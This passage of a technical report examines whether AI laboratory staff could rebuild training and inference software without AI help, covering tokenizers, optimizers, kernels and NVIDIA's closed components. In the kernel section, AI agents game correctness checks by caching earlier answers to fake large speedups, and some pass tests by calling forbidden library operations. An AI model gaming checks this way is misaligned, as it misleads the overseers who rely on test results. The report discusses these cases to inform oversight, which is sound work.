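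These records also give some cause for concern, because one engineer, Shantanu Jain, made 32 of the 51 commits. An automated check in August 2025 found that reviewers had approved only 8 of the 30 changes it examined. *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) refers OpenAI staff to internal documentation or to Jain for help. Other people at OpenAI may well know the code, but the public record doesn't rule out that only Jain does.

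The evidence from outside OpenAI is more reassuring. Other programmers have written versions of tiktoken in several languages, including one in pure JavaScript described in jsDelivr's *tiktoken*, though they made some mistakes. Hackage's *Changelog for tiktoken-1.0.3* reports that a Haskell version differed from the original on whether a wide space used in Chinese and Japanese text counts as a space. docs.rs' *riptoken 0.2.4* (2026) reports a fix for wrong tokens around Windows line endings, after which the program matched tiktoken exactly on 23.8 megabytes of text. Because riptoken dates from 2026, an AI may have helped write it, so it is weaker evidence of human skill than an older program would be.

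tiktoken also includes a teaching module that trains a small tokenizer and displays each step of the encoding. A competent programmer could probably learn byte-pair encoding from it in a day. A laboratory can therefore skip a rebuild of the merging step, but it should keep a collection of difficult strings and run them whenever the tokenizer or its text-splitting library changes. The other programmers' errors were in exactly those details.

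Checkpoint formats look even safer to skip. A Safetensors file, which stores model weights, begins with a short text header that describes each array of numbers, followed by the raw numbers. A 2 × 3 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes 12 bytes, so if it sits at the start of the data, its header entry gives the number type, the shape [2, 3] and the byte positions 0 to 12. A programmer who knows this could quickly write a program to read the file.

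*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, April 2026) announced that the Safetensors file format had moved to a neutral organisation, with no breaking changes. Tens of thousands of models use the format, and two Hugging Face employees lead the project day to day. Safetensors replaced formats based on pickle, Python's own storage system, because opening a pickle file can run malicious code. Even a file format may therefore need replacing when people find a security problem.

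But the file format is only a small part of a checkpoint system. It doesn't determine whether a program saves the optimizer's step count or its place in the data, where Wen and colleagues found silent faults. Hugging Face also plans to add code that lets each GPU load only its own pieces of a model, and support for more compact number formats, so the code around the files will keep changing even if their layout doesn't. A laboratory can skip the format and still test whether its staff can rebuild the code that stops and resumes a training run.

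### Inference engines

vLLM is at the other extreme. Luu reports 1,918 commits in June 2026, an average of 64 a day. RepositoryStats' *vllm-project / vllm* shows 5,755 for roughly the first 26 months of the project, up to about April 2025. In one month of 2026, then, vLLM took in a third as many changes as in its first two years.

vLLM's developers deleted its original engine in 2025, and the release notes for *v0.29.0* list 594 commits from 277 contributors, including a switch to a new version of the component that runs the model. Frequent changes also lead to urgent repairs. In May 2026, the developers had to issue two emergency patches within days of releasing version 0.20.0. One fault broke OpenAI's gpt-oss on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs when users split the model across several of them, and another made DeepSeek V4 much slower on related hardware.

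Yet the central ideas are easier to learn than the commit count suggests. nanochat's engine, including its KV cache, is about 250 lines long. vLLM supports more than 1,000 model designs and 600 types of accelerator, so many of its changes probably concern one model or one chip. A laboratory could leave most of those changes out of a test and ask people to rebuild only the cache, batching and token selection for the model and chips it uses.

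### How Muon replaced AdamW

Relying on commit counts would have led to the wrong decision about whether to skip optimizers. AdamW dates from 2017, and by 2024 it was the usual choice for training large language models. Its update rule fits on four lines, PyTorch includes it, and many courses explain it, so it looked safe to skip by every public measure.

Knowledge of AdamW became insufficient even though AdamW itself didn't have to change, because some developers began training large models with another optimizer, Muon. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in late 2024. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a modified version of Muon. Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, used Muon for GLM-4.5, released the same month.

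Muon works quite differently. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the amounts of stretching are its singular values. Muon scales down the matrix of averaged gradients and pushes all its singular values towards 1 by applying this formula five times to each value s:

s ← 3.4445 × s − 4.7750 × s³ + 2.0315 × s⁵

Suppose a matrix has singular values of 0.9 and 0.1. After five rounds they are about 0.68 and 0.71, so an update that was nine times stronger in one direction is now about equally strong in both. The program gets the same result using matrix multiplications, without calculating the singular values.

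Jordan and colleagues chose the arbitrary-looking coefficients to raise small values quickly, and accepted results scattered between roughly 0.7 and 1.2. Someone who knew only AdamW could not have guessed this. An engineer who mistook the scatter for an error and changed the formula to settle at exactly 1 would need more rounds to raise the small values.

Moonshot's engineers also saw attention scores grow out of control. Whenever the largest score exceeds 100, their remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce queries and keys. If the largest score is 400, QK-Clip multiplies both sets of weights by √(100/400) = 0.5. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the largest falls to 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100.

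People who know only AdamW could still use it to train a simple replacement model, but they would have to learn Muon before they could faithfully continue an interrupted Muon run or find a fault in one. The laboratory should therefore ask whether its staff know its current optimizer, since public teaching material tends to cover the previous one.

### What have people stopped writing?

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026 and covered by Fortune (2026) the next day. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

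Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on what is counted. In a 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI models were writing 90% of code at the company, then added that this applied to many teams, not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share of merged lines was nearer 50% at the time, but that the figure might be closer to 90% if single-use scripts were included. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish a number with a clear definition.

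The 2026 figure largely meets that request. It covers only lines merged for production, not the scripts and experimental code that the company's leaders had included in their estimate of 90% or more. Anthropic calls it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. So Redwood Research's objection to the 2025 claim is not a good reason to reject the 2026 figure.

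Even if Claude writes a high share of the code, people may not be writing less than before. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 80%, the other 160 lines come from people or other software. People would write fewer lines than the 100 merged in 2024 only if Claude and other software together wrote more than 87.5% of the current total.

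The lines may not be comparable either. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, points out that AI-written code may use more lines to do the same job. An early-2025 METR trial gives a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines. If that applied to Claude's code, 80% of the lines would be about 69% of the work. Kwa also notes that some of the extra code is barely useful and nobody would have written it by hand.

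Still, Kwa thinks people now write very little code by hand, and remarks from Anthropic employees fit that view. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks were selected, so they don't show how common the experience is.

People are also getting less practice at finding faults. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, which would normally take two or three days. At vLLM, a nightly program looks for new test failures and identifies both the failure and the commit that caused it about 70% of the time, so the person on duty usually starts from a correct diagnosis. This is faster, but fewer people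 spend days learning how a fault spreads through the stack.

None of these figures is broken down by layer. If Claude writes 95% of the web interface and 30% of the optimizer code, the laboratory can learn almost nothing about its optimizer from a company-wide figure. The laboratory needs its own count for each part, starting with the safety-critical ones.

### Kernels

Kernels change partly because chips change. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs replaced wgmma, the matrix instruction in its Hopper GPUs, with tcgen05, so kernels built on wgmma have to be rewritten. Older kernels that still run may leave much of a new chip's speed unused. FlashAttention-2 reached only about 35% of the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, while FlashAttention-3, written for Hopper, reached up to 75%.

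Until recently, experts stayed in practice by doing this work. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, had AI agents write three kernels for NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, and compared them with FlashInfer's kernels. People set up the process, supplied references and redirected the agents when they got stuck, but did not write, edit or review the kernel code. The table gives average speeds relative to plain PyTorch.

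| Kernel | FlashInfer | Agents | Agents relative to FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which earlier tokens to attend to | 52× | 1,101× | 21× |
| Attention to the chosen tokens | 10× | 181× | 18× |
| Mixture of experts | 47× | 93× | 2× |

The largest number needs context because the first kernel could take a shortcut in 69 of the 128 test cases. It chooses the 2,048 most relevant tokens, so if a text has no more than 2,048, it can choose them all without calculating any scores. On longer texts the kernel was still 107 to 756 times as fast as PyTorch. In a contest's official evaluation, the mixture-of-experts kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's, compared with 1.68 for the best entry in the track for people working with agents.

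The agents still needed human supervision. Some early kernels passed the correctness checks and appeared to be more than 1,000 times as fast, but only because they saved their first answer and returned it whenever the test reused the same memory. The agents also abandoned good ideas after hitting unrelated bugs, and kept making small adjustments when they needed a new approach. Luo and colleagues conclude that limited knowledge of the field can be enough to redirect them. This is good for a company that wants fast kernels but worrying for a rebuild test, because a team can now produce excellent kernels without anyone learning how to write one.

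A study from the month before had the opposite result. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, took 30 operations from Alibaba's live AI services and gave them to six coding agents. They scored each kernel against the shortest time the hardware could theoretically allow:

shortest time = max(F / P, M / β)

F is the number of calculations, P the number the chip can do per second, M the amount of data to move, and β the amount the chip can move per second. If an operation needs at least 1 millisecond for calculation and 2 milliseconds for moving data, the shortest possible time is the larger of the two, 2 milliseconds, so a kernel that takes 20 milliseconds scores 10%.

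The best agent averaged 10.7%, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used. Agents often passed the correctness tests by calling ready-made PyTorch operations. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max gave correct results in 84.8% of cases but used the required kernel language, FlyDSL, in only 43.8%.

Differences in setup help reconcile the two studies. Luo and colleagues spent about 1.9 billion tokens on three kernels, let the agents search the web, gave them detailed notes on the chip, and intervened when progress stopped. Yang and colleagues gave their six agents 30 operations and no web access, and the hardware included an unnamed non-NVIDIA chip. When they built their own agent and gave it 298 files of example kernels and 244 documents about optimization, it outperformed Alibaba's hand-tuned kernels on both attention operations in a case study.

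Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly lacked specialist knowledge, which seems right. Much of that knowledge came from people who had written kernels by hand. If people stop doing this once agents are good enough, agents may have to write the notes for the next generation of chips too. People also need to understand how kernels fit together. NVIDIA's VibeTensor had fast kernels, but the system as a whole was slow.

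A laboratory doesn't have to test every kernel. In Alibaba's data, the top five of the 30 operations account for about 64% of the GPU time, and the 20 smallest for about 20%. Suppose a laboratory rebuilt the top ten and ran the other 20 with library operations that took three times as long. The total time would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times the original, which would be tolerable in an emergency.

### Model designs that change during training

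Most large language models are still transformers, a basic design that dates from 2017, so model code might seem a better candidate to skip. But doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) is an early sign that the design could change. The company, which develops AI systems, put an agent inside a training run and let it alter the data, the objective, the optimizer's rule and the network itself. The agent writes small programs and inserts them as new layers.

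In one experiment, a transformer had learned classical algorithms for problems of certain sizes but failed at the sizes in between. The agent's layers raised its accuracy at those in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model being modified, and its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. doubleAI describes many of the new layers as "alien". One calculates gradients of the model's internal values while the model is producing its answer, and uses them to correct itself.

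These are small experiments, and no major laboratory is known to train its main models this way. If one did, past commit counts would be useless, because the design could change several times within a run. Someone who understood every published transformer might still be unable to rebuild that model's code.

### A rule for skipping and for looking again

Know-how should decide whether to skip a part, and the rate of change should decide how soon to reconsider. A laboratory could skip a part when all three of these conditions hold:

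1. At least two current employees have written it, or changed it substantially, without AI in the past year. Alternatively, an engineer chosen at random can build a small working version in a day, without AI, from material the laboratory would have in an emergency.
2. Their knowledge covers the version the laboratory uses now.
3. Automatic checks of the part run whenever its code or one of its dependencies changes.

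The thresholds of two people and one day are judgements. Two people are better than one because one may leave, and a day is short enough for the laboratory to repeat the exercise. If a part's failure could be catastrophic, the laboratory should require the one-day exercise even when two people qualify. The exercise matters most for parts that rarely change, because the staff have had little reason to work on them.

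| Part | How it changes | Provisional decision |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair merging | About one commit a month in tiktoken | Skip, but keep the difficult strings |
| Checkpoint file format | No breaking changes in the 2026 move | Skip, but test saving and resuming |
| Optimizer | Rarely, then by replacement | Skip only if staff know the current one |
| Inference engine | 64 commits a day in vLLM | Test the core |
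| Most-used kernels | With each GPU generation | Test |
| Rarely used kernels | With each GPU generation | Skip if slower library versions work |
| Model code | Slowly so far | Skip while people can explain the whole design |

The laboratory could review slow-changing parts once a year and fast-changing ones every three months. It should review a part immediately if someone replaces its algorithm, new chips arrive, an AI rewrites most of it, or one of the two qualified people leaves. If the randomly chosen engineer can't finish the one-day version, the part goes back into the next full rebuild test.

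## Where should the line be drawn at CUDA, NCCL and other vendor software?

Much of NVIDIA's software beneath PyTorch has public source code. This includes NCCL, the library for collective communication; CUTLASS, a set of C++ templates for writing fast matrix kernels; and NVIDIA's Linux kernel modules (unrelated to GPU kernels), the part of the driver that runs in the core of the operating system. cuBLAS, the library for matrix arithmetic, is closed, and so is the compiler that produces the GPU's final instructions. A laboratory can therefore draw the line at a different depth for each component.

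### What is open and what is closed

The table gives the position in August 2026.

| Component | Job | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Trains large transformers on many GPUs | Public |
| TensorRT-LLM | Speeds up the serving of language models | Public |
| NCCL | Moves and combines data between GPUs | Public |
| CUTLASS | Helps programmers write matrix kernels | Public |
| Linux kernel modules | Connect the operating system to the GPU | Public since May 2022 |
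| cuBLAS | Does matrix arithmetic | Closed |
| CUDA runtime | Lets programs start kernels and manage GPU memory | Closed |
| ptxas | Produces the GPU's final instructions | Closed |

NVIDIA's list of open-source projects includes the first five components but not cuBLAS. The open kernel modules are now the main version, and NVIDIA says its Grace Hopper and Blackwell systems require them. They are only part of the driver, though, and NVIDIA still ships the firmware that runs on the GPU as prebuilt binaries.

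ptxas matters because every CUDA kernel depends on it. As Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, explain, a program first becomes PTX, an instruction language that NVIDIA documents and keeps the same across GPUs. ptxas then turns PTX into SASS, the instructions for one generation of GPU, and NVIDIA publishes no specification for SASS. People can therefore write a kernel by hand and read its PTX, but they have no official description of the instructions that the GPU finally runs.

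Even public code may be poorly understood outside the company that wrote it. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes NCCL's internal design as "largely opaque" even though its source is public. The documentation explains how to call the library, but doesn't clearly explain how it maps the connections between GPUs, chooses an algorithm or manages buffers. Three of the paper's nine authors worked at NVIDIA, so outsiders with only the code might have found the analysis harder.

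One thing they explain is that NCCL has three ways of sending data and chooses between them while a program runs.

| Protocol | What it sends | Delay per hop | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Large chunks | About 6 microseconds | Nearly all |
| LL | 4 bytes of data with a 4-byte flag | About 1 microsecond | 25–50% |
| LL128 | 120 bytes of data with an 8-byte flag | About 2 microseconds | About 95% |

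NCCL's LL128 protocol sends a flag with the data to show the receiver that the data has arrived, which avoids a slower synchronisation step. This is safe only if the hardware writes all 128 bytes together. If it split the write, the flag could arrive before some of the data and the receiver would use whatever was in memory, so NCCL turns LL128 off on systems that can't guarantee a single write. Someone who rebuilt the protocol from its data format alone could miss that condition, and their code might then pass its tests on one machine and silently corrupt gradients on another.

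### What the CUDA licence allows

The 7 January 2025 version of NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* for CUDA forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any part of the toolkit. Under these terms, a team may not take cuBLAS apart to learn how to rebuild it, but it could still write its own matrix library from textbooks and public documentation.

It is less clear whether the ban covers tests that only send inputs to a component and record the outputs. Several research groups have published such tests of NVIDIA GPUs, but a laboratory should ask its lawyers before planning a large programme of them.

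NVIDIA also states that it has not tested or certified the toolkit for systems whose failure could threaten human life or cause catastrophic damage. It supplies the software "as is" and limits its total liability to $10. These terms protect the company from lawsuits and don't show that the software is unreliable. But a laboratory that considers its kernels safety-critical can't cite NVIDIA's licence as evidence that they are safe.

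The termination terms matter most for a laboratory that plans to rely on stored copies. NVIDIA may end the agreement if it decides to stop providing the toolkit in a country or judges that continued use is no longer commercially viable. The user must then stop using the toolkit and destroy every copy. A large customer may have negotiated better terms and should check them before counting a stored copy as a backup.

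### Four possible lines

For each component, a laboratory can choose among four approaches. The costs below are rough judgements.

| Line | Cost | What a pass shows | Loss it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a fixed version | Days, plus storage and spare hardware | The stored version still installs and runs | A faulty or incompatible update |
| Run behavioural tests | Weeks of a specialist's time | The component behaves as expected on the tested inputs | Accidental faults that the tests can trigger |
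| Run a substitution test | Weeks for one library, months for a new kind of chip | The stack works without the component | Loss of the component, or of the vendor if the test replaces everything it supplies |
| Rebuild | Weeks for a simple version, possibly years for a fast one | People can recreate the component | Loss of the component when no alternative exists |

Where to draw the line depends on what the laboratory expects to lose. If it loses only AI help, NVIDIA and its engineers are still available, and people can keep using cuBLAS without knowing how to write it. It is then usually enough to accept a fixed version of the vendor software and test its behaviour. If the laboratory loses access to NVIDIA, it also loses repairs, new chips and perhaps the right to use the software it has. A stored copy would be little help, so the laboratory would need to have already tried a substitute.

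To accept a fixed version, the laboratory has to fix the toolkit, the driver and the GPU model together, and keep some of those GPUs in working order. Saving an installer is not enough, because an unchanged program can get new machine code when someone moves it to a newer GPU. According to Valpey and colleagues, if a program contains no SASS for the GPU it is running on, the driver translates the program's PTX at run time. The arithmetic can change too. One PTX instruction used the tensor cores, the GPU's special circuits for multiplying matrices, on two generations of GPU, but on the next generation, Ampere, it used slower circuits that round differently.

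### How much behavioural tests can show

Research on tensor cores gives a good idea of how far people can get without seeing inside a component. A tensor core adds a group of products to an earlier total c:

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ

NVIDIA's PTX documentation leaves the order of addition and the rounding unspecified. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked them out for eleven GPU models, from the V100 to the B200, as follows:

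1. They gave the GPU designed inputs, each meant to reveal one property, such as how many products it adds at once.
2. They wrote a software model with the properties they had found.
3. They gave the GPU and the model the same random inputs, usually 10 million at a time, and compared every bit of the results.
4. When the results differed, an expert studied the failures, worked out which property was missing and corrected the model. They then repeated the comparison.

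The comparison showed something the designed inputs had not: a V100's sum can depend on how a product was formed, even when the product's value is the same. When the GPU adds 2.25 and two products of 2⁻²³ each, it returns the correct sum, 2.25 + 2⁻²², if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but returns 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25.

In binary, 2.25 is 10.01. The V100 keeps 23 places after the point. It leaves the product of 1.5 and 1.5 as 10.01, so the tiny products still fit in the last place. But it stores the input 2.25 as 1.001 × 2, which moves the point one place to the left. The last place is then worth 2⁻²², so the GPU drops both tiny products.

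Models based on the designed inputs alone were often wrong. In one test with 16-bit numbers, they gave a different result from the GPU for 22.5% of inputs on the V100, 15.5% on the A100 and 13% on the H100. The corrected models had no mismatches.

Random inputs can miss a property too, if testers choose the wrong range. A GitHub user reported a mismatch that led Khattak and Mikaitis to a special rule for extremely small numbers. In one range of tiny inputs, a model of the A100 without this rule was wrong in 0.006% of cases. In another range, it was never wrong, so even many more tests there were unlikely to reveal the rule.

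Testing every input is impossible, since one common size of 8-bit calculation has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs and 10 million tests cover about one in 10⁷⁰ of them. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that the mechanism they found is simple enough for broad sampling, combined with designed edge cases, to give strong evidence. Their argument is convincing for accidental faults, because a design rule usually affects a whole range of numbers, but much less so for sabotage. If a planted fault affected one input in a billion, 10 million random tests would have about a 1% chance of triggering it.

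Choosing better test inputs helps reveal how a GPU rounds. Valpey and colleagues described possible tensor core designs as formulas and used an automated theorem prover to find inputs for which the designs would give different results. They found that earlier researchers had slightly misidentified the rounding. The GPU drops the extra digits of each number before adding, instead of rounding the exact sum towards zero. For 1 − 2⁻³⁰, rounding the exact answer towards zero gives a number just below 1, but dropping the digits of 2⁻³⁰ first gives exactly 1.

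A person still had to decide which designs the prover should consider. Khattak and Mikaitis likewise say that fully automating their method is an open problem, because an expert has to interpret the mismatches. A laboratory that relies on behavioural tests therefore needs someone who can make these judgements, and should include them in its plans for working without AI.

#### DeepSeek's 14 bits

Behavioural tests can also uncover weaknesses that matter in real training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly in FP8, an 8-bit number format, on NVIDIA's H800 GPUs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its engineers found that the GPUs' tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding FP8 products. In a preliminary test on random matrices, where each result was a sum of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

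Such an error builds up over many additions. For example, with 14 bits, a total of 256 can change only in steps of 1/32. If the GPU then adds 1,024 products of 1/64 each, it drops them all because each is smaller than one step. The total stays at 256, when it should be 256 + 16 = 272.

DeepSeek couldn't repair the chip, so it changed its own kernel. The new kernel adds 128 products at a time in the tensor core, then moves the partial sum to ordinary GPU circuits that keep a 32-bit total. In the example, each group of 128 products adds up to 2, so eight groups add the missing 16. DeepSeek found this remedy without NVIDIA's source code or chip designs.

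Later work supports the finding. Both *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) and Khattak and Mikaitis give the precision as 13 bits after the binary point, or 14 including the leading bit. The newer B200 keeps 25 bits after the binary point.

Khattak and Mikaitis also found that the result depends on the instruction. On an H100, one FP8 instruction keeps 13 places, while another first converts the numbers to 16 bits and keeps 25. Testers therefore have to use the same instructions as the laboratory's real kernels, or they may approve arithmetic that the laboratory never uses.

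#### Checking a GPU with an ordinary processor

Once people know a tensor core's arithmetic rules, they can reproduce its results on other hardware. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this on a CPU for three generations of NVIDIA GPU. In 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, every result matched the GPU's bit for bit.

To find the order of addition, Hawkeye gives a group of products very large values that cancel out, such as 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, and makes all the others tiny. If the GPU adds the group by itself first, the large values cancel before they meet the tiny ones, and the answer is the same as if the group had been zero. If the GPU adds a tiny value while a large one is still there, the tiny value is lost. By trying different groups, Badash and colleagues found that Ampere GPUs add the earlier total and the first eight products together, then add the other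 eight, while Hopper GPUs add all sixteen at once.

With an exact copy of the arithmetic, testers can compare results without a tolerance, so they won't mistake a small fault for a rounding difference. But the method is very slow. On an Apple laptop chip, Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. At that speed, the matrix multiplications in one nanochat training step, which eight GPUs finish in half a second, would take about a week. A laboratory could use such a tool to check a random sample of multiplications, but not a whole training run.

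A model of the chip also doesn't cover the library that uses it. Khattak and Mikaitis don't try to reproduce CUDA's matrix routines, because there may be many of them and the software picks one based on the matrices' size and format. Hawkeye doesn't yet cover larger operations such as attention. Testers can check cuBLAS itself by reusing the exact whole-number test for the parallelism layer, with matrix sizes from real training.

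### Replacing the vendor's software

The easiest substitution test keeps the NVIDIA GPU and replaces only cuBLAS. A team could write the most important matrix kernels with CUTLASS or in Triton, an open-source language for GPU kernels. A pass shows that the laboratory can manage without cuBLAS. It doesn't show independence from NVIDIA, because the kernels normally still depend on the company's ptxas assembler and driver.

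To test for the loss of NVIDIA, the team has to move to different hardware, such as AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs. But AMD's communication library, RCCL, grew out of NCCL's public code, so the two could share an old fault.

Testers can't expect the new hardware to produce identical bits. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) conclude in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that software settings can't remove the differences between vendors, or even between one vendor's hardware generations. AMD's MI100 adds groups of four 16-bit products exactly and rounds only at the end. By their description, the MI100 would return 2.25 + 2⁻²² in both versions of the V100 example.

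AMD's next generation lost some of this accuracy. In the 16-bit format FP16, the MI100 can use numbers as small as 0.00003, but the MI210 and MI250 don't support numbers that small. A model with many tiny gradients could therefore train well on the MI100 but badly on its successors.

Testers can set a fair pass mark by comparing both stacks' results with those of a slow 64-bit calculation. If the new stack's errors are about as small as the old one's, the difference between their results is usually harmless. Testers should then train a small model on the new hardware and check that its loss falls within the range from repeated runs on the old hardware.

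Some companies have already moved models between vendors for ordinary business reasons. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) uses DeepSeek's set-up on NVIDIA's H800 as a guide for running the same models on Huawei's system. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from three companies, which is evidence that its inference engine doesn't depend on NVIDIA alone. But each extra platform brings its own faults, such as the compiler fault Anthropic had on TPUs in 2025.

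These moves don't show that people could repeat them without AI help. A laboratory that worries about losing NVIDIA and AI at once would have to run the substitution test under the same rules as a rebuild test. Even if it passed, it would still need more hardware, because one borrowed AMD machine is enough to test the software but not to train a large model.

### Rebuilding a communication library

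NCCL is the best candidate for an actual rebuild, because a simple version is short and useful. Its most important operation adds up numbers from all GPUs and gives every GPU the totals. One way to do this is to arrange the GPUs in a ring. Suppose three GPUs start with these numbers:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPU 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| GPU 2 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

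1. Each GPU sends one number to the next GPU in the ring, which adds it to its own. GPU 0 sends 1 to GPU 1, which gets 11. GPU 1 sends 20 to GPU 2, which gets 220. GPU 2 sends 300 to GPU 0, which gets 303.
2. Each GPU passes on the sum it has just made. GPU 2 gets 111, GPU 0 gets 222 and GPU 1 gets 333, which are the three totals.
3. In two more rounds, the GPUs pass the totals around the ring until each has all three.

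With n GPUs, each one sends 2(n − 1) pieces, and each piece is 1/n of the data. Eight GPUs therefore need 14 rounds, and each sends 1.75 times the size of its data. The time is roughly:

time ≈ 14 × delay per hop + 1.75 × size of data / speed of the link

On a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second, NCCL's Simple protocol would take about 17.5 milliseconds for 1 gigabyte of gradients, and the delays would hardly matter. LL would take at least twice as long because it uses at most half the bandwidth. For a few kilobytes, only the delays matter, and the 14 rounds would take 84 microseconds with Simple but 14 microseconds with LL.

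A rebuilt library with only the Simple protocol could therefore average gradients at nearly full speed, but it would be much slower for an inference engine that splits a model among GPUs and exchanges small messages for every token. A team could start with an even simpler version, slow but easy to check, that copies data to ordinary memory and sends it over standard network connections, as NCCL does when it lacks faster hardware.

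People could also write a basic matrix library to replace cuBLAS, though matching its speed would take much longer. To rebuild ptxas, the team would have to know SASS, which NVIDIA doesn't document, and the licence forbids them to learn it by reverse-engineering NVIDIA's compiler. The realistic choices for ptxas are to accept a fixed version, test its output, or switch to another vendor's hardware.

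### Bought-in software in medicine and aviation

Makers of medical devices have the same problem when they use an operating system or library that they didn't write. The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), guidance from the US regulator of medical products, points out that the maker gives up control of how such software develops but remains responsible for the device. The guidance isn't binding. It recommends that makers:

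- record the exact version of the software and test the device with that version
- keep a current list of the software's known defects
- have the device check its software versions when it starts, and shut down safely if they are wrong
- repeat the tests of the whole system after a change, because tests from outside can't reveal every path through the new software

For devices that could cause death or serious injury, the FDA also asks the maker to review how the vendor developed the software and to plan for the vendor changing it or ending support. If the maker can't get assurance on these points and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software may not be suitable for the device.

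The vendor can send confidential details of its development and testing directly to the FDA instead of showing them to the maker. AI laboratories could propose a similar arrangement, in which NVIDIA lets an independent assessor examine cuBLAS and ptxas and publish a conclusion but not the code. This would give better evidence about closed software than testing it on any number of random inputs.

Aviation research is more pessimistic about evidence from testing alone. A United Technologies Research Center study for the FAA concluded that off-the-shelf components probably can't reach the assurance required for Levels A and B, the two most critical, unless they are protected by other means. The study is not FAA policy. EASA's *COTS-AEH*, a 2012 research project on bought-in electronics, examined when engineers can safely make the assumption behind behavioural tests, that any internal failure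 will be visible in a component's output.

For an AI laboratory, the most useful protection other than a rebuild test is a second safety classifier that runs on another vendor's hardware. Keeping one in service would also make the substitution test part of everyday operation instead of an occasional exercise.

A sensible starting point for a laboratory that mainly fears losing AI help might look like this:

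| Component | Where to draw the line | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL | Use a fixed version, and have people rebuild a simple ring | If the inference engine also needs a fast replacement |
| cuBLAS | Use a fixed version, test its behaviour, and replace the most-used operations once | If it is the only library behind a safety-critical part |
| Tensor cores | Test the number formats and instructions in use | When a new generation of GPU arrives |
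| Driver and ptxas | Use fixed versions, and rerun the kernel tests before any upgrade | If losing NVIDIA becomes a serious possibility |

### Is any line final?

A team could rebuild every library in the table and still depend on the compiler that translates its work. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker can hide a fault in a compiler as follows:

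1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the result, and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code is now clean, so reading it will never reveal the fault, but every compiler that people build with the installed one contains the fault. Similarly, a faulty ptxas could alter a kernel that people had written by hand and checked line by line.

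David A. Wheeler developed a defence he called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler of independent origin.

1. Use the independent compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result will contain different instructions from the suspect compiler, because another compiler produced it, but it should do the same job.
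2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler was built from that source, the two should be identical. A hidden fault would make them differ, unless the independent compiler contained the same fault. The method also requires compilers that produce the same output from the same input. In his dissertation, Wheeler used it to confirm that a version of GCC, a widely used compiler, matched its source, and to detect a Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted.

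A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which could still contain an ordinary bug. Outsiders can't apply the method to ptxas because they don't have the source, but NVIDIA or an assessor with access to the code could.

Other programmers have tried to reduce how much existing software they need to trust. In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing free software, described how they build their compilers starting from a 357-byte program, short enough for a person to check by hand. That program turns typed digits into machine instructions. They use it to build a slightly better tool, then use each new tool to build a more capable one, up to a simple C compiler and finally GCC. The process still needs an existing operating system kernel and a program to manage the build.

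Nobody outside NVIDIA can build a similar chain for its GPUs while SASS remains undocumented. A laboratory could instead build a CPU's software from a tiny seed, then use that CPU to check samples of the GPU's work with a program like Hawkeye. The laboratory would then be trusting the CPU, and Thompson warned that a fault in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

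The laboratory therefore has to stop rebuilding at some layer and trust everything below it. It should record which versions it trusts and why, and revisit the decision when one of those reasons changes, for example if the vendor starts using AI to write its compiler.

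## How can a laboratory choose layers with limited time and people?

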